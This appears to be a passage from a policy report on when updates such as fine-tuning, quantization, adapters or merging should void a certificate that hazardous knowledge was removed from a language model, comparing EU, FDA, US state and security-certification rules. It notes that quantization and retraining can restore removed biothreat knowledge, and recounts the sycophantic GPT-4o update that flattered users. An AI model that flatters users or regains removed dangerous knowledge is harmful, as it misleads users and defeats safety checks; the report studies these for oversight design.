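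CERRE uses an invented retailer to show how hard the classification can be. The retailer's software was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video, the modification is probably substantial. These cases are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
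- The retailer changes the scoring weights on a settings page that the vendor provides, without touching the code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such questions in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that are and are not substantial, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. It also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines a substantial change similarly. Under that guidance, a software update is more likely to be substantial if it makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These criteria are more relevant than a general question about compliance to someone evaluating whether knowledge has been removed from a model.

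### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so a provider that retrains its model by hand every few months may not qualify. It would then have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

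Providers therefore have a reason to cover many possible changes in the initial assessment, so that fewer later updates need a new one. A Common Criteria developer can't normally have a change classed as minor by announcing it beforehand, although the EUCC's patch procedure allows something similar.

Planning can also miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The risk software's vendor retrains it on data from more recent patients, as the vendor's plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm software's vendor tested its alarm thresholds against the old estimates, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm software.

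The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for AI medical devices. Without a plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead submit a plan with the original application. The plan should contain:

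- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them, including the data, the retraining procedure and the tests that the new version must pass
- an assessment of their impact, including the risks they may introduce.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the method in the plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the changes as "pre-authorized".

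The FDA gave a hypothetical example in a 2019 discussion paper that led to this policy. Software in an intensive care unit analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the software detects at least as many real emergencies as before. A retrained version that meets this condition can go to hospitals without further review. If the new model can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer needs a new review before advertising this, because the plan did not include that claim.

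This procedure avoids much of the argument over whether a change is minor. The FDA and the manufacturer agree on the permitted changes and the tests before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer has less room to explain away a bad result. But the FDA doesn't test each new version, and the plan protects patients only from problems that its tests can detect. In the intensive care example, a test that measured only false alarms wouldn't catch a model that raised fewer alarms because it was missing emergencies.

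### When the EU duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements but did not change the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety laws.

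The EU did not postpone the section of the Act that contains Article 43, so the duty to reassess a modified system seems formally to have applied since 2 August 2026. The duty has little practical effect yet, because the EU did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet.

If a provider released a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. Until such a change, the provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The original Act's recitals treat a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

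The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, because a provider that improves an older system may have to bring the whole system into compliance, while a competitor that changes nothing does not.

### A third of the original computing power

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company that further trains another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider has to document only its own changes and training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

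The threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that under this rule, any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The original provider's duties continue throughout that lifecycle.

This size threshold is easy to apply, but it was meant to spare small companies paperwork, not to detect danger. It would be a very poor test of whether an update has restored removed knowledge. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could be trained on roughly 183 billion more tokens before reaching a third of their original computing power. That is about 600 times the largest amount of biological threat text the researchers used when they tried to restore the missing knowledge. Quantization would barely count towards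 the threshold.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has examined an alternative based on how much a model's behaviour changes. This change can be measured directly, by comparing the two versions' overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or estimated from measurements of the modification process. Comparing answers would be more useful for detecting whether a model has relearned removed knowledge, provided the questions covered that knowledge, because an overall capability score could stay almost the same while the model relearned one narrow subject.

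### Triggers in the EU code of practice

The AI Act places additional duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer that signs the code must give the AI Office a report for each model, explaining why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable.

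The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation "has been materially undermined". Examples include changes to the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, access to new tools, and more computing power when the model runs. If the developer causes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model, but it need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

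The explanation serves much the same purpose as the assurance baseline. The code also covers unchanged models, because serious incidents and better evaluation methods can undermine the explanation. Re-assessment under Common Criteria is voluntary, but a developer that has signed the code must act once it has reasonable grounds for doubt.

Two other triggers apply whether or not there is doubt. The developer must run lighter evaluations at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This second requirement doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

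As in Common Criteria maintenance, the weak point is that the developer decides whether a change has undermined its own explanation. A developer that hasn't tested whether removed knowledge has returned in a quantized model may have no reason to suspect a problem. The regular evaluations partly make up for this, but only if they test for such problems.

### Developers' own policies

Leading developers also publish safety policies that set out when they will test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers promise stronger protections if a model crosses a threshold, so they need a rule for when to check whether a model has crossed one.

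Some of these rules have set fixed thresholds for compute and time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Developers often rewrite these policies, so the figures are best read as examples of the approach.

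Anthropic's rule measured progress from the last model that had a full assessment, a useful feature it shared with Common Criteria. A series of small updates could therefore trigger a new assessment. But both policies were designed to detect models that had become much more capable overall, and an update can restore a removed subject without making a model noticeably better at anything else.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies more on effects. It covers new frontier models and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covers changes in how people can use a model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. These two examples are highly relevant to a recovery claim because they give people outside the company the means to retrain the model, even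 though the original weights stay the same.

### State laws on frontier models

California and New York have laws for developers of frontier models, which both states define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

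*California SB 53* (2025) does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to describe in their published safety framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Common Criteria similarly lets the developer classify a change first, but under SB 53 no authority has to agree with the result. Customers and officials can at least compare a developer's decisions with its published method.

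SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days (DLA Piper, 2025). The law doesn't define "material modification" either.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same trigger. As amended, it requires a developer to publish its report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only build applications on someone else's model are exempt. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

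Both triggers lead to a public report, which is much less than a new evaluation by an independent laboratory. Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the same law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit does not depend on the developer's view of its own updates. But a developer may release several versions between audits, so the audit could not serve as a check on each release.

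### GPT-4o: harmless changes that did harm together

A developer can misjudge a change that it considers small, as OpenAI did with one update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The version it released on 25 April 2025 was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

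*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of customer feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

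Common Criteria has a rule for minor changes that are major in combination, and in this case it would have been a reason to check the changes together. But OpenAI did test the combined version, which did well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

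Testing the final version is therefore necessary, but the tests must also cover the property that has changed. This is easier for an issuer of removal certificates, because the certificate names the knowledge that should be absent.

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process afterwards. It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some new versions early. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It concluded that no launch should be considered small, and promised to announce future updates whether or not they seemed subtle.

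Few of the legal triggers would clearly have applied to this update. The one-third threshold does not cover original providers, and a developer that considers an update subtle is unlikely to call it a substantial modification. The EU code covers changes in a model's tendencies only when they bear on large-scale risks, and OpenAI noticed this change only after release.

### Effect, size and the calendar

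| Rule | What leads to a new check or report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Effect |
| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Effect, within limits set in advance |
| EU guidelines for companies that modify a general-purpose model | More than a third of the original training compute | Size |
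| EU code of practice | Doubt about the developer's risk explanation, or six months for its most capable models | Effect and calendar |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies of 2024 | A fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute, or some months of fine-tuning | Size and calendar |
| OpenAI policy of 2025 | An unexpected gain in capability, or new conditions of use | Effect |
| California and New York | A "substantially modified" version | Unclear, and in California large developers explain their own method |
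| Illinois | An annual audit from 2028 | Calendar |

None of these rules requires a developer to show that removed knowledge is still absent after an update. CERRE lists unlearning among the changes to a model that may affect its compliance. Removing knowledge from a high-risk system could therefore be a substantial modification, while a later update that brought the knowledge back would count as one only if it affected the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act's requirements.

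The EU code comes closest to covering updates that restore removed knowledge. If a developer justified releasing a model partly on the grounds that weapons knowledge had been removed, an update that restored the knowledge would undermine that justification, and the developer would have to reassess the model before releasing the update. However, the code does not specify a test for whether removed knowledge has returned. It also would not help someone whose personal data was restored, because the code is concerned with large-scale risks and this would hardly count as one.

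## Which model updates should void a knowledge-removal certificate?

The rules proposed here adapt the change rules of Common Criteria and FIPS 140 to removal certificates, which neither scheme covers and no authority yet issues.

The old checkpoint keeps its certificate after an update, because the update doesn't change it. The issuer only has to decide whether the certificate also covers the new version. Here, an update "voids" the certificate if the new version is uncertified until a laboratory tests it.

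### Earlier proposals for AI systems that change

Several researchers have suggested change rules for AI that resemble those of the two schemes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, comes closest to Common Criteria by proposing an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to the robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour may need a new evaluation. The paper also warns against releasing an update merely because average benchmark scores have improved. The warning also applies to knowledge removal, since a model that has regained dangerous knowledge may well score higher on average.

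Other proposals are stricter about retraining. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that retraining creates a new model, so the safety case for the old one (the structured argument that it is safe) may no longer be valid. Under the assessment catalogue in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a developer that retrains a model on new data must meet all the training and testing requirements again.

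*AI Model Registries* (2024) is more lenient. It suggests that developers register similar models as one family and hold every member to the reporting standards of the most capable one. That may work for a register, but a single round of fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge in one member of a family and not the others. A family certificate would be safe only if a laboratory had tested every member.

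The most developed proposal for language models is Usama and Qadir's *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which tests whether an update changed a model only where the developer intended. Before training, the developer describes the kinds of request that the update should affect and publishes a hash of the description, so that nobody can change it later. After training, an auditor sends users' requests to both versions of the model and measures how often their decisions differ on requests outside that description. Usama and Qadir call this rate leakage. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answers, and can stop as soon as there is enough evidence that leakage is below a limit such as 5%.

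Most ordinary updates would fail the 5% limit. When Usama and Qadir trained adapters for one subject or policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were in the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, but accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points because most of the new mistakes and new right answers cancelled out. Updates passed when the training also taught the new model to copy the old one's decisions on other subjects. The auditor then needed a few hundred to a few thousand requests.

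This is a good way to check a developer's claim that an update is narrow, but it needs adapting for removal certificates. If one request in 1,000 concerns the removed subject, an update could change the answer to every such request and add only about 0.1 percentage points to the leakage. An issuer could avoid this by drawing test questions only from the removed subject. But the method compares only the two models' answers, so it can't measure how much knowledge further training would bring back. A new model that has learned to copy the old one's answers may still be easier to retrain on the removed subject.

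### A classification of updates

The table assumes a certificate that makes all three claims, about behaviour, recovery and training history.

| Update | Closest category in the two schemes | Evidence affected | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name or corrected documentation | Common Criteria minor change, FIPS vendor update (VUP) | None | Correct the public listing |
| Same weights on new hardware or serving software | FIPS operational environment update (OEUP) | Behaviour tests | Confirm the hash and the precision, then repeat a sample of the behaviour tests |
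| Quantization | Smart card code moved to a different type of memory (major) | Behaviour and recovery tests | Void until the laboratory has tested the quantized file |
| New system prompt, filter or retrieval source | Common Criteria change to the product's surroundings, or major if the certificate relies on them | Behaviour tests | Void the behaviour claim until retested |
| Adapter | Common Criteria major change, FIPS update (UPDT) | Both kinds of test, and the training records | Void for the combination, but not for the main weights alone |
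| Fine-tuning | Common Criteria major change, FIPS update (UPDT) | Both kinds of test, and the training records | Void until retested |
| Merging with another model | Common Criteria major change, FIPS full submission if the other model has no certificate | Both kinds of test, and both models' training records | Void until retested |
| Continued pretraining | FIPS full submission | All | Void, with a full evaluation |
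| New base model | New product in both schemes | All | New certificate |

The last row has a direct precedent in Japan's Common Criteria scheme, which does not allow maintenance for new products derived from a certified one, however similar the two are.

Moving unchanged weights to new servers can change a model's replies. Usama and Qadir found that grouping requests into different batches, which slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations, changed the substance of 11–21% of replies in open-ended chat. A laboratory that compared replies before and after a move would therefore find many differences that the move did not cause. It should first run the certified model twice on the old servers to measure this normal variation, then check whether replies from the new servers differ by more than that.

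The new serving software may also quantize the model. Some programs convert weights to a lower precision when loading them, so the model in memory differs from the certified one even though the file on disk still matches the certified hash. The certificate should therefore state the precision at which the model runs.

If the model avoids the removed subject partly because of its system prompt, the prompt is part of the evidence for the behaviour claim. The Common Criteria guidance for smart cards treats many new settings as minor, such as turning a transmission protocol on or off, but it covers only functions unrelated to security, so it doesn't justify treating a change to that prompt as minor. A new retrieval source may matter even more, because it can put the removed facts into the model's prompt.

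Customers use the main weights and the adapter together, so a certificate for the weights alone may not cover what they run. They could easily miss this, because an adapter leaves the hash of the main weights unchanged. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several adapters may erase the safety assumptions behind the evaluation of each one. A laboratory would therefore have to test the combination that the developer releases, even if every adapter had passed separately.

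Detaching an adapter normally restores the certified model exactly. But if the knowledge removal is itself stored in an adapter, as in some of the experiments by Hu and colleagues, anyone who detaches that adapter gets all the knowledge back. The certificate should then list the hashes of both the base model and the adapter, and should not make a recovery claim if outsiders can download the two separately.

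Customers who fine-tune a certified model should lose the certificate for their version. NIST applies the same rule to users who modify a cryptographic module.

### How the answer depends on the claim

A certificate that covers only the model's behaviour is the easiest to void, but it also takes the least work to renew because the laboratory can rerun its test questions automatically.

If a certificate makes a recovery claim, changes to the prompt or filter do not matter, because anyone who has the weights can ignore both. Changes to the weights do matter, although a developer could object that the laboratory has already tested the model against worse. Suppose the certified model withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject, and the update is 500 steps of training on customer service conversations. The update appears to be a much milder version of an attack that failed.

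This is fair evidence that the updated model still can't answer the questions, but not that it would pass the recovery test. An attacker who adds 10,000 steps to the updated model reaches 10,500 in total, more than the laboratory tried. The update's steps may also be no milder than the laboratory's, since Yoon and colleagues restored removed names with questions about different authors.

For a claim about training history, the issuer would mainly check records. Quantization and a new prompt don't affect the claim, and neither does fine-tuning if the developer can show that the new data contains none of the excluded material. Merging is harder because the developer also needs records for the other model, which another company may have trained. The certificate's exact wording also matters. If a developer trains its model on text written by a second model that still has the removed knowledge,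 the developer can truthfully say that it never used the excluded documents, but not that its model is equivalent to one that never trained on them.

### Quantization: recompilation or relocation?

Developers quantize models to run them more cheaply, and they usually want the models to behave as before. Quantizing is much like recompiling a cryptographic module for another computer, which NIST lets a vendor do without laboratory tests if the source code stays the same. By analogy, a developer could quantize a certified model without new tests and take responsibility for the result.

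Recompiling a validated module is a weaker analogy for quantizing a model than it seems. NIST makes no statement about whether the recompiled module works correctly or how strong its keys are, but buyers may still find the original validation useful because they know a laboratory examined the same source code. A knowledge-removal certificate would certify nothing about a quantized model if its issuer made no statement about whether that model still lacked the knowledge.

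Quantization is closer in effect to moving a smart card's code to a different type of memory. The code stays the same, but the evaluators' measurements may no longer hold. Quantization likewise leaves the model's design unchanged but alters nearly all its weights, and rounding them to 4 bits has undone removals that looked complete at full precision. Quantization should therefore be classed as a major change.

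The smart card guidance also lets the amount of testing vary from one major change to another, and an issuer could do the same. A short check may be enough for an 8-bit version if the laboratory has already seen the same removal method survive 8-bit rounding in several similar models. A 4-bit version should get the full recovery test until there is much better evidence.

An issuer could avoid much of the problem by testing quantized versions from the start. Anyone who downloads a model can quantize it, so a recovery test for downloadable weights ought to include quantization. If the developer later releases a quantized file identical to one that the laboratory produced and tested, the laboratory only has to compare the hashes. The test result would not cover quantization followed by further training unless the laboratory had tried that combination too.

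The laboratory should test the file that customers will use. NIST prohibits operational testing of a module with an emulator, which imitates the module, or a simulator, which runs its design before the module exists. Researchers often simulate quantization by rounding the weights but still calculating at full precision. This is convenient for an experiment, but Khan and Sohel's implausible 8-bit results show why a certificate should not depend on it.

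### Why not copy the 30% rule?

A limit on the share of changed parameters would differ from the FIPS limit, though it would be easy to apply because a program can compare two checkpoints in minutes. The FIPS limit applies to parts of a module that have separate functions, such as a self-test or a service. NIST lists 13 characteristics that must be identical before two versions can share a certificate, including their algorithms, key sizes and user roles. A model's parameters have no such separate functions, because each one contributes to many answers and each answer depends on a huge number of parameters.

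The count would also depend on how the developer packages an update. A common type of adapter stores the change to a matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the adapter contains

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers,

which is 0.8% of the 16.8 million weights in the matrix. If the developer merges the adapter into the matrix, nearly all 16.8 million weights change. The model gives almost exactly the same answers in both cases, but one version of the update is far below 30% and the other far above it.

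Some changes would exceed the limit without having any effect. For example, renumbering the neurons in each layer moves most of the weights to new positions, but the model still computes the same results. Small adapters within the limit can also do harm, as the wide leakage in Usama and Qadir's experiments suggests.

Counting removed topics would make more sense than counting parameters. If a certificate covered 20 topics, the laboratory could report how many had changed scores. But the issuer shouldn't tolerate a change in 30% of them, because the return of one dangerous topic may be enough to defeat the certificate's purpose. Even under FIPS 140, a vendor that stays below the 30% limit still has to meet every requirement.

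### Three small updates

Suppose a laboratory's recovery test ends with 1,000 four-choice questions, on which guessing would give about 25%. The certificate sets a limit of 30%, and the certified model scores 27%. The issuer lets an update keep the certificate if it adds no more than 2 points to the previous version's score. The developer then releases three updates, each of which adds 1.5 points:

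| Version | Score after the recovery test | Change from the previous version | Change from the certified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 27.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 28.5% | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Update 2 | 30.0% | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Update 3 | 31.5% | +1.5 | +4.5 |

Every update is within the allowance, but the third takes the score over the limit. The score also understates the rise because it includes lucky guesses. If the model can answer some questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, the share it answers without guessing is (score − 25) / 75. That share more than triples over the three small updates, from 2.7% to 8.7%.

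Drug regulators know a similar problem as "bio-creep". If each new drug may be slightly worse than the last approved one, the drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software, measuring the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. The approval policy tolerated a loss of up to 5 points.

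When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up clearly worse than in the original software. Policies that required an update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version prevented this. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the software first improved a good deal and then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparing updates only with the original was not enough there. An update could lose most of the earlier gains and still match the original, so approved versions varied widely in quality.

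For a removal certificate, the fixed limit matters most. The issuer should test each version against it and report the total change since certification, as Japan's Common Criteria scheme requires for repeated maintenance. A version that loses an earlier improvement but stays safely below the limit still meets the certificate's claim.

The example so far assumes that the laboratory can measure the scores exactly. In practice, a score on 1,000 questions depends partly on which questions the laboratory happened to choose. For the certified model and the first update, the standard error of the difference, its typical random variation, is

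√(0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000 + 0.285 × 0.715 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020,

or about 2 points. The true rise of 1.5 points is smaller than that. A statistical test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it only about 12% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the laboratory would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.285 × 0.715) / 0.015² ≈ 14,000

questions per model, if it used independent samples. It may be hard to write 14,000 good questions about a narrow subject.

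Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number needed. If only a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, about 3,500 questions are enough. But a model that has lost the knowledge is mostly guessing, and its guesses may change easily. Usama and Qadir prove that a small shift in a model's scores for the possible answers can change its choice only if the top two were already close, which is probably common when it doesn't know the answer. The recovery test also includes retraining, which gives slightly different results each time, so the laboratory has to repeat the retraining as well as ask more questions.

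A developer that reports "no significant difference" after 1,000 questions has therefore shown very little. The issuer should ask for evidence that the new version is below the limit, just as Common Criteria makes the developer demonstrate that a change does no harm. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 30%, a laboratory using 1,000 questions would need a score of about 27.6% or lower. The certified model passes this test but the first update fails it, which stops the drift immediately.

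Honest developers will sometimes fail this test by chance. An update that left the true rate at exactly 27% would still fail about a third of the time. With 14,000 questions, the highest passing score rises to about 29.4%, and such an update would almost never fail. The first update in the example would normally pass, and the second would normally fail. A developer that wants to release many updates therefore has a good reason to pay for a longer test.

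### An impact analysis report for a model

The Common Criteria headings for an impact analysis report need only moderate changes to suit a model:

1. **Identification.** The certificate, the version of the tests, and the hashes of the certified checkpoint, the new one and any adapters.
2. **Changes to the model.** Every round of training, merging, pruning or quantization since the certified checkpoint, including those in earlier reports, with the settings used.
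3. **Changes around the model.** The system prompt, filters, retrieval sources, tools, serving software and running precision, and whether customers can now fine-tune the model or download it.
4. **Data and ancestry.** The sources of new training data, the method and error rate of any screening, and the history of every other model that the developer merged in or used to write training text.
5. **Affected evidence.** For each claim on the certificate, the earlier test results and records that may no longer hold, and why.
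6. **New tests.** The scores compared with the certified checkpoint, the number of questions and retraining runs, and the smallest change that the tests could reliably detect.
7. **Conclusion.** A verdict on each change and on all of them together, with reasons.
8. **Annex.** The updated documents, training logs and test results.

The second heading should include the tools as well as the result. Under the Common Criteria guidance, a developer whose smart card software changes should provide the source code differences, the build output and the tool versions. For a quantized model, the equivalent would be the conversion program, its version and settings, and any sample text it used to choose the rounding.

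Common Criteria requires the developer to identify new tests and state their purpose, but it has no separate heading for them. The sixth heading also covers the smallest change that the tests could detect, which a reviewer needs to judge a negative result. The developer should have to give reasons under the seventh heading, whereas Common Criteria only recommends giving them. Saying that a model "was only lightly fine-tuned" should not count as a reason.

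Parts of the report should be public. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for auditing how developers disclose changes to their models, such as whether a model's documentation identifies the exact version evaluated and whether the developer repeats and republishes its safety evaluation after an update. A customer should be able to answer both questions from the public version of the report. The issuer could leave out the sensitive questions and details of the recovery technique, but it should publish the verdict and the total change since certification.

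### Should any change to the weights void the certificate?

The simplest rule would void the certificate after any change to a model's weights, until a laboratory has tested the new version. Common Criteria starts from a similar position. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not apply to version 1.0.1, and that maintenance exists to deal with this. An issuer of removal certificates could start from the same strict position but allow far fewer exceptions than Common Criteria does.

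The main argument for the strict rule is that nobody can yet predict from an update's description whether removed knowledge will return, so a developer that calls its own update harmless is mostly guessing. The rule also prevents small changes from accumulating unnoticed, because the laboratory tests every version against the same limit.

Cost and delay are the obvious objections to recertification. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports interviews with practitioners who work with Common Criteria and with aviation software standards. They complained about both, and the paper concludes that current practice is incompatible with frequent releases. It also notes that a certificate has minimal value if the evaluation takes longer than the product's life.

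Testing a model may be much cheaper than testing a chip. The longest retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried used 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. That takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. One modern AI chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under nine hours. A model a hundred times larger would need about 860 hours of chip time, which a cluster could provide in a day. The laboratory would have to repeat the retraining for several techniques and random starting points, but it could automate nearly all the work.

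Labor is likely to cost more than computing. An expert may need weeks to look for new ways to recover the knowledge, and the authority needs time to review the results. The issuer could reserve the expert search for full evaluations and run only the automated tests after a small update. A small update would then void the certificate for days rather than months.

Another objection is that the rule voids certificates over harmless changes, such as converting a checkpoint to a new file format. The issuer can solve this by calculating a second hash from the weights themselves, in a fixed order and number format, so that the hash changes only if their values change.

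More worryingly, the rule could discourage repairs. A developer may find that its certified model gives dangerous medical advice and need to retrain it quickly. If the repaired version loses its certificate, customers that require one may stay with the faulty model. As with an urgent security patch, the developer should release the repair uncertified, and the laboratory should test it ahead of other updates. The issuer should not extend the certificate to the repaired version in the meantime, because training that repairs one fault can restore removed knowledge.

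The strict rule also does not apply to changes that leave the weights the same, so a certificate that covers the model's behaviour needs a separate rule for changes to prompts, filters and retrieval sources.

The strict rule seems right for recovery claims at present. It is too strict for some updates, but the available evidence does not reliably show which ones. A laboratory could collect that evidence by recording the result of every retest, along with the type of update and the removal method. If updates of one type kept passing, the issuer could shorten the test for that type and still run the full test on a random sample of them.

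This would take many results. If 59 similar updates passed in a row, the issuer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such updates fail. A single developer releasing an update every six weeks would need almost seven years to reach 59. Issuers would therefore have to pool results from many developers and decide which models and updates are similar enough to count together.
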